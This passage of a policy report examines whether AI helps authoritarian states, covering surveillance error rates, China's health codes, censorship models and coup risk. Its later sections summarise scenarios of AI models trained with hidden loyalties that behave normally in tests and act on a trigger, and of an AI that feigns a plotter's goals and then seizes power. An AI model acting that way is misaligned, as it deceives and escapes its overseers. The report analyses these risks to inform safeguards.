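Their arithmetic is right for a single scan with a 1% error rate, but it doesn't show that better AI couldn't help. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent people would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. The police could also check everyone on the first list again. If the second check were also 99% accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it too would leave about 100 false alarms.

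| After | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second independent check | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Third independent check | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Each check removes 99% of the remaining false alarms but only 1% of the remaining threats. A few more threats are missed each time, so the trade-off remains, but it is much less severe. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one.

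Human officers could do some of this already. If they spent an hour on each of the 10,000 files, the work would take about five full-time staff a year. If the system scanned the population every week and flagged a different 10,000 people each time, it would take about 260. A general-purpose AI that could read each person's messages, travel records and police file might do the same work far more cheaply, but no public study has tested this forecast in a police force.

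The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. Checks that use the same phone records will often make the same mistake. If a man is flagged because he shared a flat with an activist, a second system that uses the same address may flag him too. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the innocent people the first had flagged, 5,000 would remain. A second run of the same AI model would be a particularly poor check, because it would have the same training and probably the same biases.

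If surveillance identifies a woman at Sunday's demonstration, the police can check the match against her phone's location or her employer's records. Whether she will join a demonstration next year may not be settled yet. It could depend on whether she loses her job and how many other people are already in the street. In Kuran's model of revolution, the same person stays at home when few others protest and joins when many do. If who will protest depends on events that haven't happened yet, additional checks can't identify those people in advance.

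Preventive arrests also make the system harder to improve. If the police detain everyone it flags, they never find out who would have stayed at home anyway. Their records may then list thousands of prevented threats, with no way to tell how many were real.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept part of this distinction. They agree that AI works well for finding or recognising a known suspect, and their argument is about systems that search a whole population for unknown threats. It is therefore compatible with *AI-tocracy*, because police can reduce protest by identifying people who took part in the last protest, even if they cannot predict who will start the next one.

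The Moscow metro's facial-recognition payment system, Sfera, officially exists to make travel easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. People who had protested before described being arrested ahead of major holidays, when no protest had taken place. Because the police already had a list of names and could accept that some people on it had planned to stay at home, they didn't need to predict accurately what each person would do.

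A regime may also tolerate mistakes. In Xinjiang, the police feed data from cameras, phones and many government records into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the Chinese government justifies on security grounds. Sania and colleagues found that the police collected data with advanced technology but used simple rules and arbitrary signs, including people's emotions, to choose whom to detain. The errors didn't stop the mass detention of Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim ethnic group. A government that considers a whole population suspect can accept false positives.

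The damage false alarms do to a government also depends on how the police respond. Imprisoning 10,000 innocent people in a city of a million would probably cause widespread anger. Sending a grid worker to talk privately with everyone flagged might not, and could still discourage the ten people the government was looking for. So false positives are most serious for a government that relies on severe punishments but needs the goodwill of the people it is scanning.

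### The health codes and the protests of 2022

China's health codes were a test of whether AI surveillance prevents protest, and they covered almost the entire population. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which determined whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. The stated purpose was to control COVID-19. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people who received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

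Officials also misused the health codes. In 2022, depositors in Henan province were trying to recover their money from rural banks after a corruption scandal, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The officials targeted the depositors deliberately, so the red codes weren't false positives in the statistical sense. The codes worked as a way of blocking a particular journey, but the news showed everyone else that officials could use a public health system against them for reasons unrelated to health.

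In October 2022 a protester hung banners attacking Xi from Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The following month, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper to protest censorship. In December the government dropped most of its zero-COVID rules, and officials said the virus had weakened. The authorities also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

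Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a government tightens control until people object, then abruptly loosens it. One of the world's most extensive surveillance systems did not prevent people in several cities from protesting at almost the same time. Identifying individuals is less useful when so many people have the same complaint and can see that others share it.

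The protests are weaker evidence for the false-positive argument. Many people were angry about the lockdowns, which would have confined whole buildings and districts even if the health code had classified every resident correctly. The government also had other reasons to change the policy, including its economic cost and a variant that was very hard to contain.

The Chinese government dropped the policy that protesters mainly opposed but kept its monopoly on power, and the police could still look for participants afterwards. The protests ended quickly, which supporters of the view that AI strengthens autocracy can cite as evidence. But because the government had met the main demand, we can't tell whether the protesters stopped because they were afraid or because they had largely won.

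### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

Iran, where clerics rather than a single party hold power, used AI for a narrower task. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed street cameras to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair and bodies. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the law in public.

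The rare-threat arithmetic doesn't explain this failure, because the violation was common and a camera can see an uncovered head, which is much easier to define than a plan to rebel. Accurate surveillance loses much of its power when more people break a rule than the state can punish. Suppose that 200,000 women in a city of a million break the rule and the system is 99% accurate. It will correctly flag 198,000 of them and wrongly flag 8,000 other people, so 96% of its alerts will be right. The authorities could fine many of the 198,000 offenders automatically, but they couldn't arrest them all.

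In January 2026 Iran had its largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran's surveillance cameras didn't prevent the uprising, but they were mostly used to enforce a dress code, and Iran's surveillance was less extensive than China's. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a system like China's would have prevented the protests.

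The Iranian regime's survival depended on people who were willing to shoot, and enough of its armed men obeyed. Armed machines might one day reduce that dependence. Surveillance may have helped the security forces find particular protesters, but nothing in Anastasopoulos and Lian's account suggests that it decided the outcome. In Romania, Ceauşescu's informers could not save him once the army stopped using force.

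## How AI changes what citizens and rulers know

In Kuran's model of revolution, whether a woman joins a protest depends on what she thinks of the government and what she believes her neighbours think of it. Facial recognition can show the police where she was, but not what she thinks or believes. Chatbots and AI-written propaganda could change both. AI could also change what rulers know about the public and about their own officials, who have reasons to hide bad news.

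### A few chatbots in place of many websites

Social media let millions of people publish, which gave censors millions of accounts to watch. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, argues that chatbots are centralising information again. Only a few companies make the best models, and people increasingly turn to them for answers, much as earlier generations relied on a handful of television channels. China can block ChatGPT and control the models available at home. People with technical skills can still reach foreign tools, but most will use DeepSeek or another approved service.

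*Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) explains that Roberts's earlier work divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear works only if people know that the state may punish them. Friction makes information harder to reach, and flooding buries it under other material. Citizens may not notice friction or flooding, so these methods are less likely to provoke a backlash.

A chatbot could make censorship by friction even harder to notice. A search engine gives users a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot gives a single answer. If someone asks about a failed bank and the answer omits the protests outside it, nothing on the screen reveals the omission. For now, Chinese chatbots often refuse a question or delete the conversation, which shows the user that the subject is sensitive.

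Jennifer Pan, who measured those refusals with Xu, points out in the same interview that people can retrain China's open-weight models to remove some of the political limits, so controlling the most popular apps does not mean controlling every model. Roberts's argument would be much stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

Roberts also sees a way AI could benefit citizens. The Chinese government has suppressed most independent organisations over the past 15 to 20 years. A few AI agents could do some of their work, such as searching thousands of government documents for evidence to use in a case against a local authority, without anyone having to meet.

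Governments may influence chatbots beyond their borders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models would write flyers and poems criticising governments in different jurisdictions. It warns that applications built on major models could unintentionally spread restrictions that reflect particular governments' efforts to suppress criticism. State media in the training data can also extend a government's influence abroad, as it makes some answers more favourable to China.

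### Cheap propaganda

China produced propaganda on a huge scale before it had language models. Fortune (2016) reports an estimate by King, Pan and Roberts that the government was responsible for almost half a billion fabricated social media posts a year. Most of them distracted readers from controversial subjects rather than arguing with critics. AI makes such posts cheaper to produce, but a state that was already producing more than a million a day probably had enough of them.

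The larger change may be in the quality of propaganda. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Roberts worries about the use of such persuasive AI in information operations, though she wonders whether people will learn to discount it.

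Pan doubts that effects like these will carry over to ordinary life. People have limited attention, and a message that works in an experiment has to compete with many others outside it. In an election, for example, every party can use the same tools. The donation result partly addresses her doubt, because giving money is real behaviour rather than an opinion on a questionnaire. But it doesn't show what would happen if a rival canvasser with an equally good AI spoke to the same person an hour later.

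Pan's point about competition is weaker in a one-party state, where the government can delete the other side's messages. Her point about attention still applies, and people's own experience also limits what a chatbot can persuade them to believe. During the lockdowns of 2022, even an eloquent chatbot would have had trouble convincing people confined to their flats that life was normal.

People may also stop believing what they read. Pan notes that social media users already respond to posts by asking whether AI wrote them. She cites an economic model of politically funded media in which even fully rational readers learn less because they can't tell which reports to trust. Truex adds, from his unpublished research, that Chinese readers of the People's Daily seem to recognise its bias and correct for it. General distrust could help a regime by making it harder for opponents to agree on what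 has happened, but it would hurt the regime in an epidemic or a bank run, when officials need people to believe them.

Truex also asks whether a government could send each person the message most likely to keep them away from a protest. Roberts says research on targeted messages hasn't found large effects so far, although an effect that is small on average could still be strong for a few important people.

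Flooding and re-centralisation could reinforce each other. If AI-written posts make social media useless for news, more people may turn to chatbots, and the state has far fewer chatbots than social media accounts to supervise. But a government that fills social media with artificial opinions also makes real ones harder to find. Pan says nobody yet knows whether AI will make the public easier to monitor, because AI models can read all this text but also produce more of it.

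### What rulers can learn from complaints

Authoritarian governments run private opinion polls and accept petitions to learn what makes people angry without letting them find one another. The criticism that Chinese censors leave online has served the same purpose. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, identified this pattern of censorship by collecting millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checking which ones disappeared.

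In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a microblogging site, from 2009 to 2013. Millions of these posts discussed strikes, protests or explicit allegations of corruption. In a ProMarket article, they report that simple keyword counts, tested on 545 large events, could predict protests and strikes a day in advance with excellent accuracy. But heavier use of Weibo was associated with more strikes and protests, so the posts that could help the government predict unrest may also have helped people organise it.

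Göbel and Steinhardt's *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* found that social media recorded 74 times as many protests in three Chinese megacities as domestic news did, and ten times as many as dissident websites. Social media was especially good at capturing small, peaceful protests. The general pattern did not hold for protests against the regime itself, which a ruler would most want to know about. Most of the posts predate Xi's 2013 campaign against outspoken Weibo users.

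If a province receives 50,000 complaints in a month, a language model could group them by village, problem and responsible official, then compare them with the officials' own reports. If 300 people complain about polluted water in a county whose government reports clean water, the province could send an inspector. This would reduce the principal-agent problem, in which a superior depends on subordinates who have different interests and better information. Roberts thinks machines could reduce a government's dependence on such subordinates.

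The system would work only if the complaints reached it. A county official who knows that the province counts complaints could pressure people not to file them, or have the water complaints entered under another heading. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to adjust the data to suit their superiors, underreporting incidents when Beijing demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance. Companies selling the software may also overstate its reliability. The system's output looks more authoritative than an ordinary report, even when the same officials supplied the figures.

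### The authoritarian data problem

An AI can also fail because citizens hide what they think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang argues that repression removes useful information from the data a government needs to train its AI, so the AI performs worse as repression increases. Yang tested this with an experiment on censorship, one of the main uses of such AI in China.

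Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes how Yang collected ten million Chinese social media posts from the start of the pandemic, before companies had to treat certain posts about it as politically sensitive. He used them as a sample of what people write when they have little reason to censor themselves. He then scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, notes that the company is unnamed and the posts came from Weibo.

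Yang used those scores as a benchmark. He simulated different amounts of self-censorship and preference falsification, then tested how accurately AI trained on the altered data identified sensitive posts. Accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when users began writing what they really thought and the AI encountered language missing from its training data.

Yang then tried to repair the model. Adding more posts of the same kind made almost no difference, because the new posts had the same omissions. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which the Chinese government couldn't censor, improved accuracy significantly, but the model still did much worse than one trained on the full set of uncensored posts. A regime can therefore use free speech in other countries to censor its own citizens more accurately.

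In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) explains why the foreign posts helped only partly. People in China use puns, euphemisms and similar-sounding words to evade censors, while people on Western platforms have less need to. Foreign workers hired to write examples of dissent wouldn't know the latest slang either. Law, a Hong Kong activist in exile, advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly to avoid giving censors examples of coded language. Chinese platforms still rely on human reviewers for ambiguous posts.

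The experiment's benchmark was one company's model, which may have learned from censored posts, so high accuracy meant agreement with that company and not necessarily with the party's wishes. The early pandemic posts weren't written entirely without fear, since police had reprimanded the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning colleagues about the virus. But they contained a lot of candid criticism. Lu, Pan and Xu found in *Public Sentiment on Chinese Social Media during the Emergence of COVID-19* that criticism of the government and support for it both surged when Wuhan locked down and again when Li died.

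### Why more posts don't reveal public opinion

Yang measured whether AI could recognise sensitive posts. Rulers face a related problem in estimating how many people oppose them, and simple arithmetic shows why collecting more posts can't solve it.

Suppose 40 of every 100 people in a town oppose the mayor. The 60 supporters all praise him online, but 30 of the 40 opponents say nothing. The mayor sees 60 people for him and 10 against, so opposition appears to be about 14%. Reading a million posts instead of a thousand would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about 14%. To correct it, he needs to know how many opponents are silent, and he can't learn that from the posts.

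| Share of opponents who stay silent | True opposition if 14% of visible opinions are hostile |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Half | 25% |
| Three-quarters | 40% |
| Nine-tenths | 63% |

The mayor can't tell from the posts whether he is popular or most of the town wants him gone. If a scandal makes people less afraid, visible opposition could jump from 14% to 40% in a few days without anyone changing their opinion of him.

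Nobody knows what share of people in China stay silent, but self-censorship is common. In a survey of Chinese social media users, *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) found that 79% of respondents had experienced censorship at least once. Respondents censored themselves to avoid losing posts or accounts or being summoned by the police, and were more careful about sensitive subjects. Those who thought self-censorship was necessary were more likely to support censorship, so some people may come to accept restrictions they first obeyed out of caution.

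China may be an extreme case. In international surveys, Chinese respondents are unusually likely to skip questions about their government, while respondents in most other autocracies show no substantial sign of this. A less feared government might get better data from its citizens.

### Whether newer language models solve the problem

Current language models have an advantage over a system trained mainly on Weibo posts because they learn from text written all over the world. That text includes foreign accounts of Chinese politics and arguments against one-party rule. A model trained on it may recognise a call to protest from its meaning, even if nobody on Weibo has used those words before. A censor can also describe a new rule in ordinary language instead of collecting thousands of examples.

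Chinese censors seem to be trying to use language models for censorship. A security researcher discovered a dataset for training a language model to identify sensitive Chinese content, and TechCrunch examined a sample of it. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship, said such a model would make information control significantly more efficient and precise than keyword filters and manual review. The Chinese Embassy in Washington responded that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders against China".

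In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang warned that data from countries without internet censorship could make censorship elsewhere more efficient. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts describe influence in both directions, since propaganda from autocracies also affects AI built in democracies.

Censoring the training text could reduce the advantage. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model that has never seen forbidden material may be unable to recognise it, and that a government determined to censor should wait until after pretraining. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, showed how much the choice of text can matter. Language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action from those trained on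 Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks.

Post-training can also limit what officials learn from AI. Roberts says that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it sometimes refused or made mistakes. The state could have a company remove such refusals from a private version for officials, since Chinese models often retain information they are trained to withhold. The party already gives senior officials restricted news reports, known as internal reference, that the public may not read. An uncensored model would extend that privilege, but someone would have to decide which officials could be trusted with it.

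Language models therefore probably weaken Yang's finding about censorship. We don't know by how much, because no published test has repeated his experiment with the best models of 2026. Language models do far less to reveal public opinion, because even a model trained on every argument against the party can't determine from censored posts how many people in Chengdu agree with those arguments.

### When AI returns a ruler's mistakes to him

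In 2022 Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could reinforce an authoritarian government's errors. In their account, officials manipulate politically important data, the AI learns from it, and the government acts on the AI's conclusions. Those actions create new data that seems to confirm the original mistake. Farrell later described their case as a set of plausible claims, not an established result.

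There is better evidence for this cycle in American policing, which Pluralistic uses as an illustration. Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol, a crime-prediction system, the 2010 record of drug arrests in Oakland, California, and used it to predict where drug use would occur the following year. It picked out a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national survey indicated that people used drugs all over the city. Lum and Isaac then simulated police following the predictions and adding the resulting arrests to the data. The system then rated drug use in the same neighbourhood as even more likely.

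Something similar could happen if a ruler believed that foreign agents organised strikes. The police would investigate strikers with relatives abroad, so their files would soon contain many such people. An AI trained on those files would rate foreign relatives as a warning sign, which would seem to confirm the ruler's theory, and other possible causes, such as unpaid wages, would get less attention. Democracies make mistakes like this too, but Lum and Isaac were free to publish their findings, whereas fewer critics of an authoritarian government can safely point out its errors.

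The AI may also flatter its user. Training on people's ratings can encourage this, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. An AI that advised a ruler would be more likely to flatter him, because its developers would have good reason to fear displeasing him. If he complained that its answers about the economy were too pessimistic, they might retrain it to give more optimistic ones. China's new rules against excessive flattery would probably not help, since they exempt most work tools.

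In some ways, a ruler who wanted honest advice would still find it easier to get from AI than from ministers. He could put the same question to several systems without revealing his own opinion, or ask one for the best evidence against his policy. A minister might worry that such a request was a test of loyalty. An AI has no career to protect, but the people who maintain it do, and that might influence the answers they allow it to give.

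### The case for central planning

The historian Yuval Harari argued the opposite in 2018. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to bring all information and power to one place, and they handled it badly because no office could process so much information. Harari suggested that AI could turn this weakness into a "decisive advantage".

His argument is strongest where a government can observe what people do instead of relying on what they say, because payments, deliveries, electricity use and satellite images are harder to fake than verbal claims. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that he distrusted the economic output figures for the province he governed. He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. AI could compare official figures with this kind of data thousands of times a day.

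An indicator can become unreliable once officials know that their promotion depends on it. For example, a factory manager can leave machines running overnight to raise electricity use. Checking many sources together makes this cheating harder, because the manager would also have to fake freight and payments. But some information doesn't exist until people make choices. Records of past sales can't show a planner how many people would buy a product that no company has invented.

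Better information could lower the risk of a regime collapsing from several causes at once, and misleading information could raise it. If better information cut the risk from every cause by a tenth in the illustrative regime, the failure rate would fall from 3% to 2.7% a year, and the chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 54% to 58%. Cutting the risk of uprisings alone by a quarter would improve the regime's chances less.

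But ignorance doesn't always bring down a regime. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated grain harvests. The state took too much grain from the countryside, contributing to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. Even if Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right about how badly an AI-assisted government would make decisions, the regime might survive.

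### Evidence that would decide between the two cases

Protest counts alone can't show whether digital control helps Beijing respond to people's problems. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a rising number of public protests even as digital control has deepened. Beijing may be failing to notice or fix people's problems, or it may know about them and tolerate small protests. The monitor may also have become better at detecting protests.

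Repeating Yang's experiment with current language models would be a better test of the authoritarian data problem. Researchers could compare a Chinese model trained on filtered text with a model trained on unfiltered text, using posts written after both were trained. If both recognised new forms of dissent during a crisis, the problem would matter much less for censorship. To test whether AI can measure public opinion, they would need to compare its estimates with surveys that respondents had good reason to believe were anonymous.

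Harari's case depends more on what happens inside the government. If some provinces introduced AI monitoring before others, researchers could check whether the gap between officials' reports and independent measurements, such as satellite readings of pollution, narrowed there first. They would also need to check whether those provinces acted on what the monitoring found, because finding the polluted water would not improve government otherwise. A county official with powerful friends might persuade the province to do nothing.

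## Coups, succession and the possibility of permanent rule

A ruler who knew exactly what his officials and citizens thought would still need people to carry out his orders. They can refuse, but a refusal limits him only if he can't quickly find someone else who will obey. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's main combat units, refused to lead it into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. A military court jailed him, other officers led his troops into the city, and the army crushed the protests. In Moscow two years later, KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and an attempt by Soviet hardliners to seize power collapsed within days.

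### Machine enforcers

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will tolerate, and that AI enforcers could remove this limit. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people use them without anyone else's cooperation. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most worrying potential user, ahead of democracies and AI companies such as his own.

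No such force exists. Amodei acknowledges that the drones in the Ukraine war are not yet fully autonomous, and he is forecasting far more capable systems. He also has a commercial interest, since his company competes with Chinese laboratories and he wants the United States to stop selling them chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, have accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to influence regulation, which Amodei denies. Those accusations concern his motives and don't settle whether his argument is correct.

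Part of this argument holds even if machines are no more obedient than soldiers on average. Suppose a crackdown needs all ten of a city's unit commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI model command the units instead, and the model also has an 80% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the ruler's chance rises to about 80%. But if he needs only seven of the ten, enough human commanders would obey about 88% of the time, and replacing them would gain him nothing. Machines would therefore help a ruler most with orders that need almost everyone's cooperation. Real commanders also watch one another, so their choices are less independent than this example assumes.

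The same uniformity could hurt a ruler, because a model that refused one order to fire would probably refuse everywhere at once. He would also need people to build, charge and repair the drones until robots could do that work, though people who would never shoot a protester might still be willing to maintain the drones.

China's government said in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined them narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Such a ban would still allow a ruler to use drones that he could recall.

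### The guardian problem

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose him. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, murdered Pertinax and auctioned the throne to the highest bidder. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong's death, the head of Mao's bodyguard, Wang Dongxing, joined other Chinese Communist Party leaders in a plot against Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. Wang's soldiers arrested all four.

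Rulers have usually guarded against coups by dividing their armed forces, keeping them weak or giving command to relatives. These methods make a coup harder but also make the forces worse at fighting. Chinese leaders have added party control. The army belongs to the party, not the state, political officers serve beside its commanders, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, runs it. Xi still removes generals, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission, and accused them of serious crimes involving very large sums of money.

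A ruler who relies on drones instead of soldiers could still face a coup. Drones have no political ambitions or families to enrich, but somebody has to decide whose orders they obey, and anyone who can change that decision could turn them against the ruler.

### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, analyses in detail how plotters might use advanced AI to seize power. It considers future AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. Some of its scenarios also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought notes that there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took only a few battalions because the plotters could stop other units from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army.

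Forethought identifies three ways AI could make a coup easier. In one, a leader replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey him. Soldiers and civil servants who oppose him can resign, leak documents or carry out orders slowly, but this becomes harder once machines do the work. A government might end up with such systems without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow his illegal orders.

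An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official overseers. The head of an AI laboratory could instruct its AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next model. Each model would then help develop its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a later version was running military equipment. The system would behave normally in every test and then act on a signal. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular trigger appears, but Forethought says such deception is currently basic and easy to discover. It would also be hard today to train a secret loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing, but automating the research would remove many of those colleagues.

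The third is exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has. A small group could use it to find flaws in the army's machines, then disable some and take over others. Machines from different manufacturers might share the same flaws if one company's AI had helped design them all. The group could also build its own weapons in automated factories with few human witnesses.

Exclusive access might also help plotters carry out a coup that still used soldiers. Coups often succeed because officers expect them to and don't want to join the losing side. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

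Forethought doesn't give a probability for any of these scenarios. All of them depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote, and several also require an army to deploy autonomous weapons before they are secure. The analysis is more useful for showing where control could fail than for predicting failure.

### Who would control the system in a one-party state

Different people may hold different kinds of control over a military or police AI. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model, whoever has command rights can give it orders, and whoever controls the data centres and networks can cut it off. In China, private companies hold the weights of most leading models, and state-owned firms run many of the data centres. Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has final authority over the army, so an AI trained to respect the existing chain of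 command would ultimately obey him.

| Who can direct the system | Whom this strengthens | Main danger to the regime |
|---|---|---|
| The party leader alone | The leader against the party | Nobody can remove a failing leader |
| A majority of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body | The senior leadership as a group | The committee splits during a crisis |
| Separate commanders for the army, police and leadership guard | A leader who can play them off against one another | The commanders' machines fight each other |
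| Anyone who can secretly retrain the model | A technical insider against both leader and party | Nobody notices before the takeover |

If the leader alone gives orders to the state's AI systems, his colleagues can no longer credibly threaten to remove him. Most of the dictators in Svolik's count were removed by their colleagues. The leader would be safer, but the regime might not be, because the party could no longer replace a leader who was losing a war or wrecking the economy.

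The Chinese Communist Party could also use AI to restrain its leader. It could divide a cryptographic key among the seven members of the Standing Committee so that a major order needed approval from at least four of them. It could also train the AI system to stop obeying a leader whose term had ended. In Svolik's account, no independent body can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. An AI with fixed command rules might partly enforce one, if the allies trusted the engineers who installed it. They would also have to agree on the rules before one man became strong enough to refuse, and Xi may already be that strong.

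A technical insider could defeat either arrangement. A rule requiring four of seven keys is useless if an engineer has trained the model to accept an order without any key. The insider could also work outside the government, since an army that adapted a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would inherit anything hidden in its weights. If all seven Standing Committee members asked the same laboratory whether the system was safe, they would be relying on the people best placed to have tampered with it.

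Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several suppliers, whose models can monitor one another. The same reasoning supports letting China's laboratories compete, because a single state project would leave the Communist Party with no equally capable outsider to inspect the project's work. Competition protects the party less if all the suppliers use the same underlying model to write their code.

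Forethought designed its recommendations for democracies. Many of them rely on legislators from rival parties, independent courts or protection for whistleblowers, which a one-party state lacks or controls. Others would appeal to any ruler who feared his engineers. One is to take a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as its training ends, using a program that turns the weights into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the string. The army, the party's secretariat and the security ministry could each keep a copy of the fingerprint and regularly check the model against it. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone had already trained into the model.

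Forethought also suggests requiring high-ranking officers to command large groups of weapons through human subordinates, and giving each weapon an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. These measures would make coups harder by putting people back into the chain of command. Those people could also refuse orders, so a ruler who bought drones because he distrusted his officers would lose much of the benefit.

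Suppose machine enforcers ended all uprisings and two-thirds of the insider threat in the illustrative regime from the beginning of the report. Its yearly failure rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and its chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 54% to 74%. If the people who ran the machines posed a new risk that added one percentage point to the yearly failure rate, that chance would be only 60%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly small technical risk could cancel much of the benefit.

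### Loyalty without rewards or punishments

China's rulers can usually control officials by promoting, dismissing or jailing them, or by stopping their families from travelling. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that none of this works on autonomous AI agents. He points out that a state can't imprison a program or frighten it into confessing, and that a program may copy itself or move abroad. He adds that a program can't feel loyalty to the nation or the party, and doesn't count simulated "machine loyalty" as loyalty. He concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term.

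Veitch is right that the party's usual methods of control would fail on AI, but the party wouldn't need all of them. If developers could reliably train an AI to obey, it wouldn't need to feel fear or patriotism, and a ruler could shut down or retrain a copy that misbehaved. Veitch's conclusion depends on his expectation that autonomous systems will become unpredictable and impossible to align. No developer has shown that this expectation is wrong, or that it will remain true as methods improve.

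Even a fairly obedient AI would be harder for a ruler to predict than his officials, who are driven by fear and ambition. He may know that a general wants a larger budget and a good job for his son, and can judge what it would take to buy the general's support. He has much less idea why a model followed yesterday's order, or what it would do in a coup if two men both claimed to be its lawful commander. Ten years of good behavior is also weaker evidence of loyalty in a model than in a general, because a model secretly loyal to someone else would behave well for those ten years too.

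AI engineers can still respond to threats and rewards, so the ruler would probably use his old methods on them. He would have far fewer engineers to watch than soldiers, but each would matter more, and their work would be harder for him to judge than a general's. China's travel limits on leading AI researchers show that the state already considers some of them too valuable to lose. Such limits can keep an engineer in the country, but they don't prevent him from hiding something in a model.

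The AI might also only be pretending to share the plotter's goals. Forethought considers this case, in which a coup could succeed for a time, until the system took power from the plotter.

### Why succession threatens a dictatorship

Even a ruler who survives every plot will eventually die, and Bryan Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that this is a main reason why totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, have been short-lived. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession the key to their longevity. A founder may be ruthless and committed to his cause, but he can't guarantee that the next leader will be. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them to avoid falling behind. The officials who study those countries' science and economies are often potential future leaders, and what they learn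 can weaken their faith in the system.

An heir chosen early gains followers and a reason to want the leader gone, but a leader who names nobody leaves his colleagues to fight over the job. Mao went through several chosen successors. The last, Hua Guofeng, helped to arrest Jiang Qing's group but lost power to Deng Xiaoping within a few years. Deng then reversed much of Mao's economic policy and allowed people far more private freedom.

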